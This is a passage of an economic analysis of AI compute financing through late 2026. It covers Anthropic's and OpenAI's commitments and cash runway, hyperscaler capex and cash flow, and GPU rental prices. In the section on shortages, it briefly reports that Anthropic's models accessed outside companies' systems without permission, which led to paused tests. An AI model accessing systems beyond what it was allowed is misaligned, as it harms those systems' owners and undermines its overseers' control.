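| Microsoft | 31.4 | No, unless Microsoft seriously breaks the contract |
| xAI | up to 84.5 | Mostly, on 90 days' notice |
| AMD | over 20 | Not stated |
| Total | about 518 | |

The first four add up to $414 billion, or 80% of the total, which matches the share Anthropic described as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. For example, if Anthropic buys only $90 billion of services from Google, it still owes Google the remaining $21 billion.

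The larger totals include more contracts. The Wall Street Journal's count includes $86 billion for Nvidia chips rented from two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. Adding that to $518 billion gives $604 billion, which probably explains the figure of "over $600 billion". The Journal put the non-cancelable part at about $450 billion. After the public filing in October, Tully counted seven contracts worth $630 billion and calculated that 70% of that total, $441 billion, was fixed.

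The $807 billion figure is MarketWatch's estimate of what Anthropic might spend. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that it mixes firm commitments with possible spending, so it doesn't measure what the company is obliged to pay. Anthropic blacked out its own total in the October filing, then disclosed in November that it was between $895.4 billion and $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for data centres, electricity and computing power.

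That last total is the most authoritative, but it covers the longest period. About half falls due after 2030, with some payments running to 2045, and it's unclear how much of it Anthropic could cancel. The $447.5 billion due by the end of 2030 is more useful than any of the headline totals for judging whether money will run short in the next few years. Nearly $70 billion of that is due in the first 12 months, which leaves roughly $115 billion a year after that through 2030.

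### How a revenue shortfall becomes a cash crisis

Unlike most businesses, a developer with fixed compute contracts can't buy less when it sells less, so it has to find cash for computing power that its revenue doesn't cover.

Anthropic's figures give a sense of the risk. Its five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity, Tom's Hardware estimates. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute. Its adjusted profit was 15% of revenue, or 11% by an earlier Bloomberg figure that thezvi cites, so all its other costs, excluding stock pay, took between 27% and 31%. Suppose other costs take 27% of revenue, the lower of those figures, while the compute bill is fixed at $103 billion:

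| Annual revenue, $ billion | Compute | Other costs | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 178 | 103 | 48 | +27 |
| 141 | 103 | 38 | 0 |
| 100 | 103 | 27 | −30 |
| 68 (third-quarter pace) | 103 | 18 | −53 |

With $178 billion in revenue, Anthropic would again spend 58% of revenue on compute and would make a profit. To break even, it needs $141 billion, about twice what it was taking in during the third quarter. If other costs took 31% of revenue, it would need $149 billion. In the table, each dollar of missing revenue reduces profit by 73 cents. If Anthropic could cut compute spending in line with sales, each missing dollar would reduce profit by only 15 cents.

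The last row is a harsh case because the capacity will arrive over several years, giving Anthropic time to grow, and the company may be able to cancel some of the contracts behind the $103 billion. At the end of September, it also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit lines. Leaving out the $15 billion credit line and adding the money from its listing gives about $239 billion, enough to cover a shortfall of $53 billion a year for more than four years.

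However, some of Anthropic's funding would become more expensive if its sales fell short. The notes it can issue to Broadcom normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. If Broadcom did so, the discount would make Anthropic give up more of the company, probably when its shares were already falling.

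OpenAI's obligations are harder to estimate. It had more than $665 billion of chip and data-centre commitments in July, according to The Information as cited by Deutscher, but investors have questioned how reliable they are because some aren't binding. OpenAI can back out of the non-binding ones, which makes a cash crisis less likely but may leave the companies building data centres for it without a tenant.

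### How long would OpenAI's cash last?

OpenAI has less cash than Anthropic and uses it much faster. It hasn't published its balance for the end of September 2026, but a little over $100 billion is plausible. Ekonomist's *Halka arz öncesi OpenAI bilançosu sızdı* (2026) reports that OpenAI had $40 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $73 billion at the end of March, after burning $3.7 billion in the first quarter. It must therefore have received about $37 billion of new money that quarter, leaving up to $85 billion of the March round still to come. If OpenAI burned about $27 billion over the next six months, it would have needed $54 billion of those payments to have $100 billion at the end of September.

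The following estimate rests on five assumptions:

1. OpenAI had $100 billion at the end of September and could spend all of it.
2. It burns $15 billion in the last quarter of 2026. Its forecast of $45 billion for the year leaves an average of about $14 billion for each of the last three quarters, and spending sped up in the second half.
3. In 2027 it burns $40 billion if revenue reaches the forecast $105 billion. Spending doesn't change if revenue is lower.
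4. From 2028 it burns $64 billion a year, the average left over from its July forecast, or the same as in 2027 if that is higher.
5. It borrows nothing and receives only the share money in the table.

With the $11 billion that investors paid in November, OpenAI would start 2027 with $96 billion. Its cash would then run out in these months:

| 2027 revenue, $ billion | 2027 cash burn, $ billion | With the $11 billion only | If it fills the $20 billion round | If it also raises $50 billion in a listing |
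|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 40 | November 2028 | January 2029 | October 2029 |
| 80 | 65 | June 2028 | August 2028 | May 2029 |
| 70 | 75 | April 2028 | May 2028 | January 2029 |

The remaining $9 billion of the current round would fund OpenAI for only one to two months. A listing that raised $50 billion, less than half of what Anthropic raised, would fund about nine more months. The Financial Times reached a similar conclusion with a different method, reporting in September that OpenAI was on track to use up the March money by 2028.

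Other assumptions could move these dates. If OpenAI started with $10 billion less, its cash would run out about two months earlier in the best case. In February, OpenAI forecast that it would burn $85 billion in 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). At that rate, the cash in the table's first row would last until August 2028 instead of November. If OpenAI spent 40 cents less on compute for each dollar of missing revenue, its cash would last until July 2028 with revenue of $70 billion, three months longer than in the table.

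Overspending would do much more harm. If OpenAI met its 2027 revenue forecast but exceeded its spending plan by the same proportion as in 2026, it would burn around $105 billion and, without new funding, run out of cash in late November. OpenAI's forecasts give some reason to worry about this. In early 2025 it expected to burn $8 billion in 2026, and it raised that estimate three times before reaching $45 billion.

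Mallaby's prediction that OpenAI could run out of money by the middle of 2027 now looks very unlikely, because the company would have to burn $96 billion in six months, three times its rate in late 2026. He made the prediction before the March funding round, which changed OpenAI's financial position.

OpenAI has to act before its cash runs out, though. If it lists in mid-2027, it will have nine to 16 months of cash left at the revenue levels in the table. If the listing failed, OpenAI would still have time to sell shares at a lower price, but it would probably also stop signing contracts for chips due in 2028 and 2029, because it couldn't be sure of paying for them. A shortage of money could therefore reduce OpenAI's orders for compute a year or more before the company was in danger of failing.

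## Can the largest technology companies pay for scaling out of profits?

OpenAI might cut its chip orders long before it ran out of cash. Optimists reply that much richer companies would place those orders instead. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, train frontier models themselves, while Amazon and Microsoft rent computing power to other developers and own stakes in them. All four make large profits from older businesses such as advertising, online shopping and office software, so they don't need investors to cover a loss.

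Scaling means spending more on compute every year, so the largest technology companies can pay for it out of profits only if their older businesses and cloud businesses bring in enough cash to cover the rising spending. In the third quarter of 2026, they didn't bring in enough to cover that quarter's spending. The four companies had combined operating profits of about $127 billion and capex of $207 billion.

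### How a profitable company runs short of cash

Suppose a cloud company spends $10 billion on a data centre and the equipment inside it. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Alphabet spends about 65% of its infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and 35% on data centres, which it expects to use for seven to 40 years. With the same split, the cloud company spends $6.5 billion on equipment and $3.5 billion on a building that it expects to use for, say, 20 years.

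Depreciation, the part of that cost that accountants subtract from each year's profit, is $1.08 billion for the equipment and $0.18 billion for the building. If customers pay $3.5 billion a year and electricity and staff cost $1 billion, the results look like this:

| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Running costs | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Depreciation (no cash paid) | −1.3 | −1.3 |
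| Operating profit | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Operating cash flow (revenue minus running costs) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Capex | −10.0 | 0 |
| Free cash flow | −7.5 | +2.5 |

The data centre is profitable from the first year but takes four years to earn back the cash spent on it. If the company buys one like it every year, its free cash flow reaches zero in the fourth year and then turns positive. If it doubles its purchases every year, free cash flow falls from −$7.5 billion to −$12.5 billion to −$22.5 billion over the first three years, while operating profit rises from $1.2 billion to almost $9 billion. Negative free cash flow can be a sign of fast expansion, like the losses of Lee's coffee chain.

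The reported profit depends on a guess about how long the equipment will be useful. If better chips make these servers worthless after three years, depreciation nearly doubles and the annual profit falls from $1.2 billion to less than $0.2 billion. The company also has to buy new servers three years earlier.

### Cash flow in the third quarter of 2026

| July–September 2026, $ billion | Operating profit | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
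|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | about 40 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Amazon | 28.1 | about 42.3 | 75.8 | about −33.5 |
| Meta | 13.0 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | 45.9 | at most 63.8 | 45.2 | +18.6 |
| Total | about 127 | at most 181 | 207 | −26 |

Alphabet's cash figures come from IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Alphabet's operating profit is an estimate that takes net income of $26.2 billion and adds back an $8.7 billion loss on investments and tax at 17%, which would have been Meta's rate without a large legal charge. Amazon's and Microsoft's operating profits come from Amazon (2026) and Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release, and Meta's whole row comes from Meta (2026). Amazon's and Microsoft's capex and free cash flow come from Finance.ua's summary of a Financial Times report, and their operating cash flow is the sum of the two.

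That sum is only an upper limit for Microsoft, because its capex figure includes finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat as purchases. Microsoft will pay for the leased equipment over several years, so it did not pay all of the $45.2 billion during the quarter. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon's capex would be $78.7 billion with finance leases included.

Amazon's $33.5 billion outflow covers only the third quarter, while the free cash flow of −$42.4 billion in its press release covers the latest twelve months. The outflow for the nine months before that quarter was therefore only about $9 billion.

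Three of the four companies spent more cash than their operations generated. Alphabet had burned $5.9 billion the previous quarter, its first cash shortfall in 22 years as a public company, according to Cai and Sriram. Meta's shortfall was its first since its 2012 listing, according to finanzen.at's *Should Investors Buy the Meta Platforms Dip?* (2026).

Some of the strain was temporary. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine and stocked up on equipment for customers who buy its TPU chips outright. Meta's operating profit would have been $22.9 billion without a $9.9 billion charge for settling lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. Delays, by contrast, helped Microsoft's cash flow. The company had planned $50 billion of capex, but some outside suppliers delivered late, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. Its free cash flow would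 probably still have been positive if everything had arrived on time.

Cash from operations is growing much more slowly than capex, which is the more lasting problem. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together generated $117 billion from operations, about 3% more than a year earlier, or 7% more if Alphabet's fine is added back. The year-earlier total was roughly $114 billion, the sum of about $78 billion in capex and $36.4 billion in free cash flow. Over the same year, their capex more than doubled to $162 billion.

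### What they plan to spend

All four companies plan to spend more in 2026 than they expected at the start of the year. Fitzgerald has tracked their forecasts:

| 2026 capex, $ billion | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–740 |

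AI accounts for most of the increase in spending, but not all of the spending is on AI. Amazon's total includes robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, 2026), and ordinary cloud customers use some of the new data centres. Amazon's forecast is 72% higher than the $128 billion it spent in 2025.

Alphabet's free cash flow should be lower in the fourth quarter than in the third. The company had spent $132 billion by the end of September and needs to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion to meet its forecast. If operating cash flow stayed at its third-quarter level, free cash flow would be between −$21 billion and −$31 billion.

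Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Alphabet expects a significant increase, but neither has given a number. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion together. Bank of America forecasts $1.163 trillion for the hyperscalers, with a cash shortfall of about $163 billion, according to LaC News24 (2026). *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) mentions an industry forecast of $1.3 trillion. The forecasts may differ partly because they cover different companies.

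Bank of America's two figures imply that operations will generate $1 trillion in 2027. At their third-quarter pace, the four companies were generating at most $725 billion a year, so they would have to increase that by 38% to reach $1 trillion on their own. Adding Oracle or another hyperscaler would lower the growth needed, but the forecast still looks optimistic after a quarter in which three of the four managed 3% growth.

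SpaceX has the most ambitious plan relative to its size. Finance.ua reports that it has budgeted $88.1 billion of capex for 2026 and $278 billion for 2027. The 2027 budget is more than Amazon is spending this year and more than five times the cash SpaceX held at the end of September. It would average almost $70 billion a quarter, more than three times what SpaceX spent in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX can't pay for this plan out of profits, so its funding position is closer to OpenAI's than to Microsoft's.

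### Growth and orders in the cloud

The best reason to expect the spending to pay for itself is the growth of the companies' cloud businesses, which rent out much of the new equipment.

| July–September 2026 | Revenue, $ billion | Growth on a year earlier | Operating profit, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 46.0 | 39% | 17.8 |
| Microsoft Azure | 33.2 | 48% | — |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 103% | 11.1 |

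Amazon said AWS was growing at its fastest rate in nearly five years. Google Cloud's profit rose from $3.6 billion a year earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026), though some of the increase came from TPU sales, which bring in money once rather than every month. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply, as Chittum reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026).

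Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Two years of 40% growth would nearly double its revenue and, at today's profit margin, raise its annual operating profit from about $71 billion to $140 billion. Jassy told analysts that Amazon could fund its plan. The margin may fall, though, because much of the equipment Amazon is buying hasn't yet begun to depreciate. If all four companies' 2026 purchases had the same mix and lifetimes as the data centre in the example, they would add about $92 billion a year to depreciation, or 18% of the companies' combined annualized third-quarter operating profit.

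The cloud businesses also have large backlogs, or contracts for services they have yet to deliver. Microsoft's commercial backlog was $677 billion, 73% more than a year earlier. Google Cloud's was $561 billion, and Alphabet expects to turn more than 55% of it into revenue within two years. That is at least $309 billion, or $154 billion a year, compared with revenue of $123 billion a year at the third quarter's pace. Signed contracts alone would therefore keep Google Cloud growing for two years, as long as its customers pay.

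Several of the hyperscalers' largest customers are the loss-making developers. OpenAI's $250 billion contract made up more than a third of Microsoft's backlog in September 2026, if Microsoft had delivered little of it by then and the terms hadn't changed. Anthropic's $111 billion commitment to Google would be about a fifth of Google Cloud's backlog. The optimists' argument is partly circular, because it relies on the hyperscalers to keep scaling if OpenAI runs short of money, but part of the income they expect would come from OpenAI.

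Microsoft could survive losing OpenAI as a customer. Its ties to OpenAI brought in $10 billion of revenue in the quarter, according to Reuters' *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026). Without that revenue, and with no reduction in costs, Microsoft's free cash flow would have been around $9 billion instead of $18.6 billion. But it would have less reason to build the new data centres meant for OpenAI.

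Meta has no cloud business comparable to those of the other three, so its AI spending has to pay off mainly through better advertising and its own products. Its advertising revenue rose by 26% to $63 billion. Meta told analysts that Muse, the assistant it launched in September, was very expensive to run, but that it expected to improve cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year.

AI may also hurt Alphabet's older business, search. Google's search revenue grew by 12%, down from 17% in the second quarter and 19% in the first. Alphabet's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, said that search advertising had slowed more than expected because more people were using AI Mode, a chatbot version of the search engine in which Google is still experimenting with advertisements. If people who use AI answers click on fewer advertisements, the AI that Google funds with its search profits will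 reduce those profits. The slowdown may be temporary, because Google is beginning to show advertisements in AI Mode in more countries.

### How far can capex grow without borrowing?

The four companies' operations generated at most $181 billion in cash in the third quarter, or $725 billion over a year at that pace. They plan to spend almost exactly that much on capex in 2026. They can therefore pay for roughly the current level of spending, but capex can now grow only about as fast as operating cash flow unless they borrow the difference.

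Future growth in operating cash flow is uncertain. Amazon's rose 29% over twelve months, but the combined third-quarter figure for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta barely rose. The table shows how much capex different growth rates would allow, starting from $730 billion in 2026. The last two columns give the shortfall if the companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald expects, or $1.163 trillion, as Bank of America forecasts.

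| Growth in operating cash flow | Cash available in 2027, $ billion | Capex growth it could fund | Shortfall at $1,000 billion of capex | Shortfall at $1,163 billion of capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 761 | 4% | 239 | 402 |
| 15% | 834 | 14% | 166 | 329 |
| 30% | 943 | 29% | 57 | 220 |

The companies' capex in the third quarter was 83% higher than a year earlier. If they could spend only what their operations bring in, that growth rate would fall by about two-thirds, even in the best row of the table.

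The true shortfalls would be somewhat larger, since companies also return cash to shareholders. Microsoft spent $10.2 billion on dividends and share buybacks in the quarter, more than half its free cash flow. It could stop the buybacks if it needed the money. The companies are already saving on staff. Meta had 15% fewer employees in September 2026 than a year before, and Microsoft offered voluntary departure to about 60,000 workers.

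If growth in capex slowed or even stopped, the four companies would still add new chips each year to those they already have. They have spent just over $2 trillion on capex to date, by Fitzgerald's count, so one more year at $730 billion would add more than a third to that total.

### Borrowing the rest

The amounts in the table are within reach for 2027. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, LaC News24 reports, which is a pace of about $290 billion a year. Some of that replaced old debt. Still, most of the shortfalls in the table are smaller, and the investment bank Goldman Sachs expects the companies to add another $400 billion of debt in 2027. (LaC News24 puts the interest rate at about 11%, which can't be right for such strong borrowers. Even Anthropic paid 8.5% on debt that nobody guaranteed.)

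In the third quarter, Alphabet raised more than four times its cash shortfall: $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from selling new shares gradually at the market price. It ended the quarter with $265 billion in cash and securities it could sell. One investor told Cai and Sriram that capex of $300 billion in 2027 could scare the market. If Alphabet spent that much and its operating cash flow stayed at the third-quarter pace, it would be short by about $131 billion that year. Its cash and securities would cover two years of that shortfall.

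Meta has less money to spare. It held $82 billion at the end of September and may have to pay up to $18.6 billion under its legal settlement. It is also moving some construction off its books. Two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas are expected to cost $41 billion, of which Meta will invest 20%. Outside investors own the rest, and Meta will pay rent once the buildings open in 2028 and 2029. This reduces the cash Meta needs now but adds to what it will owe later.

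Both companies plan to raise much larger sums. According to Finance.ua, Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta announced plans to issue $95 billion with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Alphabet's share sales so far may be part of the $85 billion.

Borrowing could not carry the recent growth for long. Going from $730 billion to $1 trillion means growth of 37%. Suppose capex kept growing at that rate while operating cash flow grew by 15% a year:

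| $ billion | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | 1,000 | 1,370 | 1,877 |
| Operating cash flow | 834 | 959 | 1,103 |
| Shortfall | 166 | 411 | 774 |

The companies would have to raise about $1.35 trillion in three years, equal to 16% of the investment-grade corporate bonds now outstanding. Lenders might lend that much if the cloud businesses kept growing, but they would be lending more each year against profits that weren't keeping up. If the companies instead held capex at $1 trillion after 2027, operating cash flow would overtake it in 2029.

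S&P expects something closer to the second path. It forecasts that these four companies, Oracle and SpaceX will together have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and recover by 2029, 王 writes. Analysts expect Alphabet's free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable. Microsoft expects its free cash flow to remain positive for the full financial year ending in June 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue*. These forecasts assume that spending growth slows or that cash from customers catches up, neither of which had happened by October 2026.

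### What can shareholders stop?

Investors reacted badly to the October results. Alphabet's shares fell by 12.6% on 29 October, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). It was the worst trading day in the company's history and erased around $500 billion of its market value. Meta's shares fell by more than 7% the day after its results, and Amazon's fell by about 7% in after-hours trading. Microsoft's shares rose after hours, even though it spent almost as much on capex as Alphabet, so investors apparently cared less about the amount spent than about whether cash from the business covered it. But Alphabet had also missed forecasts for advertising and profit, so the cash outflow doesn't fully explain the fall in its shares.

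When its share price falls, a company has to sell more of itself to raise the same amount, but for a company of Alphabet's size the effect is small. Before the fall, Alphabet was worth nearly $4 trillion, so raising $85 billion entirely from new shares would have meant selling about 2.2% of the company. After the fall, it would have meant selling 2.5%. A lower share price also reduces the value of the shares employees receive as part of their pay, so the company may have to give them more.

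At Amazon and Microsoft, no founder holds most of the votes, so unhappy shareholders could in principle replace the board. Meta's shareholders can't, because its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds shares with extra votes. Selling ordinary voting shares to pay for data centres would gradually weaken his control, so Meta plans to introduce a new class of shares without votes in January 2027. These shares are meant to raise cash while protecting Zuckerberg's control, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

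Meta will first give shareholders one non-voting share for each share they own, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Jumps 3% After-Hours After Q3 Revenue Beats Expectations*. This works like a share split and raises no money, but Meta can then sell more non-voting shares to investors. A founder with 60% of the votes would still have 60% after such a sale, although his portion of the profits would shrink.

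Founder control lets Meta keep spending against its shareholders' wishes, but if it needs more money than it has, investors must be willing to buy its new shares or lend to it. The cost of insuring Meta's debt against default reached a record in October, CNA reports, which suggests lenders had become more worried, even though they were still lending.

Cai and Sriram write that investors worry both that the companies will overspend and that they will spend too little and fall behind rivals. An executive who cut capex sharply might please the investors who worry about overspending, but the share price could still fall if a competitor then released a better model.

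Existing contracts would slow any change of course. By the end of September, Alphabet had committed $924 billion to future purchases and another $152 billion to other obligations, including leases that hadn't started. Some of these commitments run beyond 2031, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). The two sums together equal more than five years of capex at the 2026 rate, although they also cover energy and inventory for resale. A new board could decline to sign more contracts but would still have to pay for much of what the old one had ordered.

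On the day of Microsoft's results, Oracle said that its capex would peak in this financial year and the next, and promised to raise no more than $20 billion of additional financing for AI through its 2030 financial year.

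## Has money or something else limited computing power so far?

Oracle's promise to limit its financing is an example of money holding back construction, while Microsoft's late deliveries are an example of supply doing so. Both mean fewer new chips for AI developers, but only Oracle's case supports the argument that losses limit progress. If developers mainly lack chips, memory or electricity, extra money would mostly push up prices, and slightly less money might change little.

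### How to tell the limits apart

| What limits compute | Chip rents | Deliveries | Unused capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little money | Fall | On time, until builders cancel projects they can't fund | Finished data centres stand empty because renters can't pay |
| Too few chips, buildings or power stations | Rise | Late | Almost none, except chips waiting for electricity |
| Too little demand, after builders added more than customers want | Fall | On time | Finished data centres stand empty although renters have money |

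Falling chip rents don't prove that money is short, because overbuilding has the same effect. Better chips can also lower the rent of older ones. Suppose a chip rents for $10 an hour, and then a new chip that does twice as much work becomes available for $12 an hour. The old chip is now worth at most $6 an hour, so its rent falls by at least 40%, even though nobody has less money and no chip is idle.

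Unsold chips are ambiguous evidence too, because they can result from a shortage of power as well as a shortage of money. A company with the money for 10,000 chips won't buy them if its data centre has no electricity yet.

### How fast has compute grown?

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Spending is only a rough guide to compute, because newer chips do more work per dollar while rents have risen. An Epoch AI analysis summarised by clawdbytes (2026) measured OpenAI's compute more directly. OpenAI tripled the electrical capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, and because newer chips also do more work per watt, its computing power grew about fourfold each year. That brought it to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip Epoch AI uses as a unit for comparing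 compute. Anthropic had significantly less at the end of 2025, though probably more than a million.

World supply has grown more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found this slowdown statistically insignificant and suggested that it might only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

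OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their computing power faster than the world's supply grows only by taking a larger share of it. clawdbytes reports that if their compute quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, their combined share would double in less than three years and reach about 80% within five. Google and Meta want many of the same chips, so that share would probably stop rising sooner. After that, no amount of money would let all the frontier developers grow faster than chip production.

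### Shortages up to October 2026

Rising rents for Nvidia's AI chips suggested a shortage of supply for most of 2026. An H100 cost slightly under $2 an hour in January and nearly $3 in August, according to figures from the data company Silicon Data reported in 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). The newer B200 rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. By October, the rent for the H200, an improved H100, was 160% higher than in January, and even the six-year-old A100 cost more than in January (Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*). Those October figures come from the price tracker Ornn via Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), which summarizes the same data, gives an increase of 143% for the H200.

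Old chips normally lose value as better ones arrive, so rising rents for old chips are good evidence that customers wanted more compute than they could get. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June by estimating that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that the supply of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging limited AI chip output in 2025. An AI chip combines stacks of this memory with a logic die, which does the calculations, and joining them is called advanced packaging and takes specialised equipment. The supply of logic dies did not limit output. The constraint has probably eased somewhat since then. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, and because the newer TPUs are more powerful, the total computing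 power it shipped doubled.

Shortages of buildings and electricity seem to have become a larger part of what limits computing power. Fitzgerald reports that late deliveries of outside capacity led Microsoft in October to cut its 2026 capex forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion, a cut of only 3%. Amazon may have had a worse problem. TecnoAndroid's *SpaceX cerca GPU NVIDIA GB300 per Grok* claims that Amazon bought about €4.3 billion of Nvidia equipment in October that it couldn't yet power, but TecnoAndroid is a minor site and gives no source.

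Permits may become harder to get. 世界新聞網's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* reports that public opposition to data centres is growing in the United States and that Democrats, who are about to take control of Congress, have proposed restricting where companies can build them or pausing construction. These are proposals, so they can't explain shortages in 2026, but a construction ban would limit compute however much money developers had.

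Safety and security concerns also held back some training in 2026. Anthropic delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to better protect its technology from theft, The Indian Express reports from the prospectus. Anthropic also suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises after its models accessed outside companies' systems without permission. These pauses, which weren't caused by a lack of money or chips, limited how Anthropic used its compute rather than how much it had, since chips that aren't training a model can serve customers or run other experiments.

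### Why did rents fall in November 2026?

*The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) reports that on 20 October, Musk told SpaceX investors that hyperscalers and dozens of smaller companies had "hounded" the company to rent out more compute. Five weeks later, SpaceX cut its prices. *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, in The Information, then described a "sudden overhang of supply", with sellers offering discounts and faster delivery to clear their stock.

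Reports of how far rents fell vary widely:

| Type of rental | Change in price |
|---|---|
| Multi-year leases on some of Nvidia's most advanced chips | −30% to −40% in a few weeks |
| SpaceX's asking price for small, short-term B200 and B300 clusters | −20% to −35% |
| New three- to five-year B200 and B300 leases signed by Featherless AI | up to −20% from the October average |
| Average contracts for B300 and GB300 chips | −10% from October to November |
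| B200 rented by the hour | −8.8% from 8 to 24 November |

The largest fall made headlines, but NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* attributes it to one unnamed executive at a company that runs AI models for customers. The last two rows are broader averages, from the research firm SemiAnalysis and from Ornn, and show declines of about a tenth.

A few weeks of falling rents in November don't establish a lasting surplus. The declines followed a steep rise, and SpaceX's new price of $10 to $12 an hour (Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*) is still more than twice what a B200 cost in January by Silicon Data's figures, although the two prices cover different kinds of contract. Rents can also recover quickly. H100 and B200 rents fell by about 23% in the first quarter of 2026, then rose well above their January level.

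Part of the fall in chip rents probably comes from a shortage of money. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) reports that more expensive financing had reduced AI companies' demand for Nvidia chips. But it also attributes the fall to construction bottlenecks, which leave buyers with nowhere to put new chips, and to a US export order that left more chips for sale inside the country. The export order can lower American chip rents without changing the number of chips in the world or the amount of money available to pay for them.

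Newer chips may explain why prices fell more for long leases than for hourly rentals, since later competition doesn't matter to a customer who rents a B200 for an afternoon. A five-year lease signed in November 2026 runs until late 2031, and for most of that time Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, will compete with Rubin and its successors.

Chips for large training runs may still be scarce. Musk said that rents were falling for groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer but rising for large clusters with fast connections between the chips (EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026)). SpaceX rents out chips, so he has an interest in saying this. But in early December he also publicly sought GB300 chips for SpaceX to rent to run Grok, accepting only chips that were already running, and a buyer gains nothing by claiming that prices are rising.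 SemiAnalysis, which had reported the 10% fall, said it didn't reflect weaker demand (Investing.com's *Musk*).

SpaceX is looking for a new tenant for about 50,000 H200s because Anthropic reportedly won't renew its lease on them. This is weak evidence that Anthropic is short of money. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) calculates that the cluster would bring in about $2.2 billion a year at SpaceX's asking price. That is 6% of what Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX once all its capacity arrives, which is $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic may simply prefer newer chips. Neither company has confirmed the report, and Musk says Anthropic has asked about renting another 10 gigawatts.

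Weak demand is a more serious possibility. Brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they didn't need (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). One of them took in tens of millions of dollars a month, so it didn't seem short of cash. At a trading event for chip contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. 世界新聞網 cites a TechCrunch report that total AI spending had stalled on two platforms that track it, because customers' token use hadn't grown enough to offset lower prices. If that continued across the industry, the problem would be overbuilding, and investors would soon have a reason to provide less money.

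TechCrunch also reported on 3 December that the main rental indexes had stayed fairly stable, which suggests that some companies had rented too much and others too little. The indexes draw mostly on smaller cloud companies, so they don't show much about prices at Amazon, Microsoft or Google. November's evidence fits an easing of an extreme shortage better than a loss of funding for frontier developers.

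### Who has run short of money?

The best evidence of a money shortage comes from neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips and often borrow to buy them. According to Waters, an independent newsletter writer, CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded about 18% in late November. Investors demand that much only when they see a serious risk of default. But banks were arranging a $4.5 billion loan for the company, secured by its chips and a contract with Meta. CoreWeave could apparently still borrow when a richer customer had promised to pay.

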